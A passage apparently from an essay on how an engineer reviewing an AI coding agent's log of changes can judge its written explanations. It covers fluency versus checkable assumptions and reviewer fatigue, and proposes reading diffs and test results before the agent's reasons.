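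None of these studies varied how well an agent wrote its reasons while keeping their accuracy the same, so the effect of fluency itself is still unknown. The evidence suggests that readers scrutinize less when an explanation mainly presents a sensible process. An explanation seems more helpful when it states an assumption the reader can dispute. In the job-queue entry, the engineer can question "I tested with empty jobs and one worker", while a well-written paragraph about the importance of speed might only reassure her.

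The order in which she reads the entries may also matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. She will probably be skimming by the thirtieth entry. She could start with the entries on which the most later work depends, and look at the diff and test results for each before reading the agent's reasons. She would then form her own view of the retry loops before reading that the agent had moved them.
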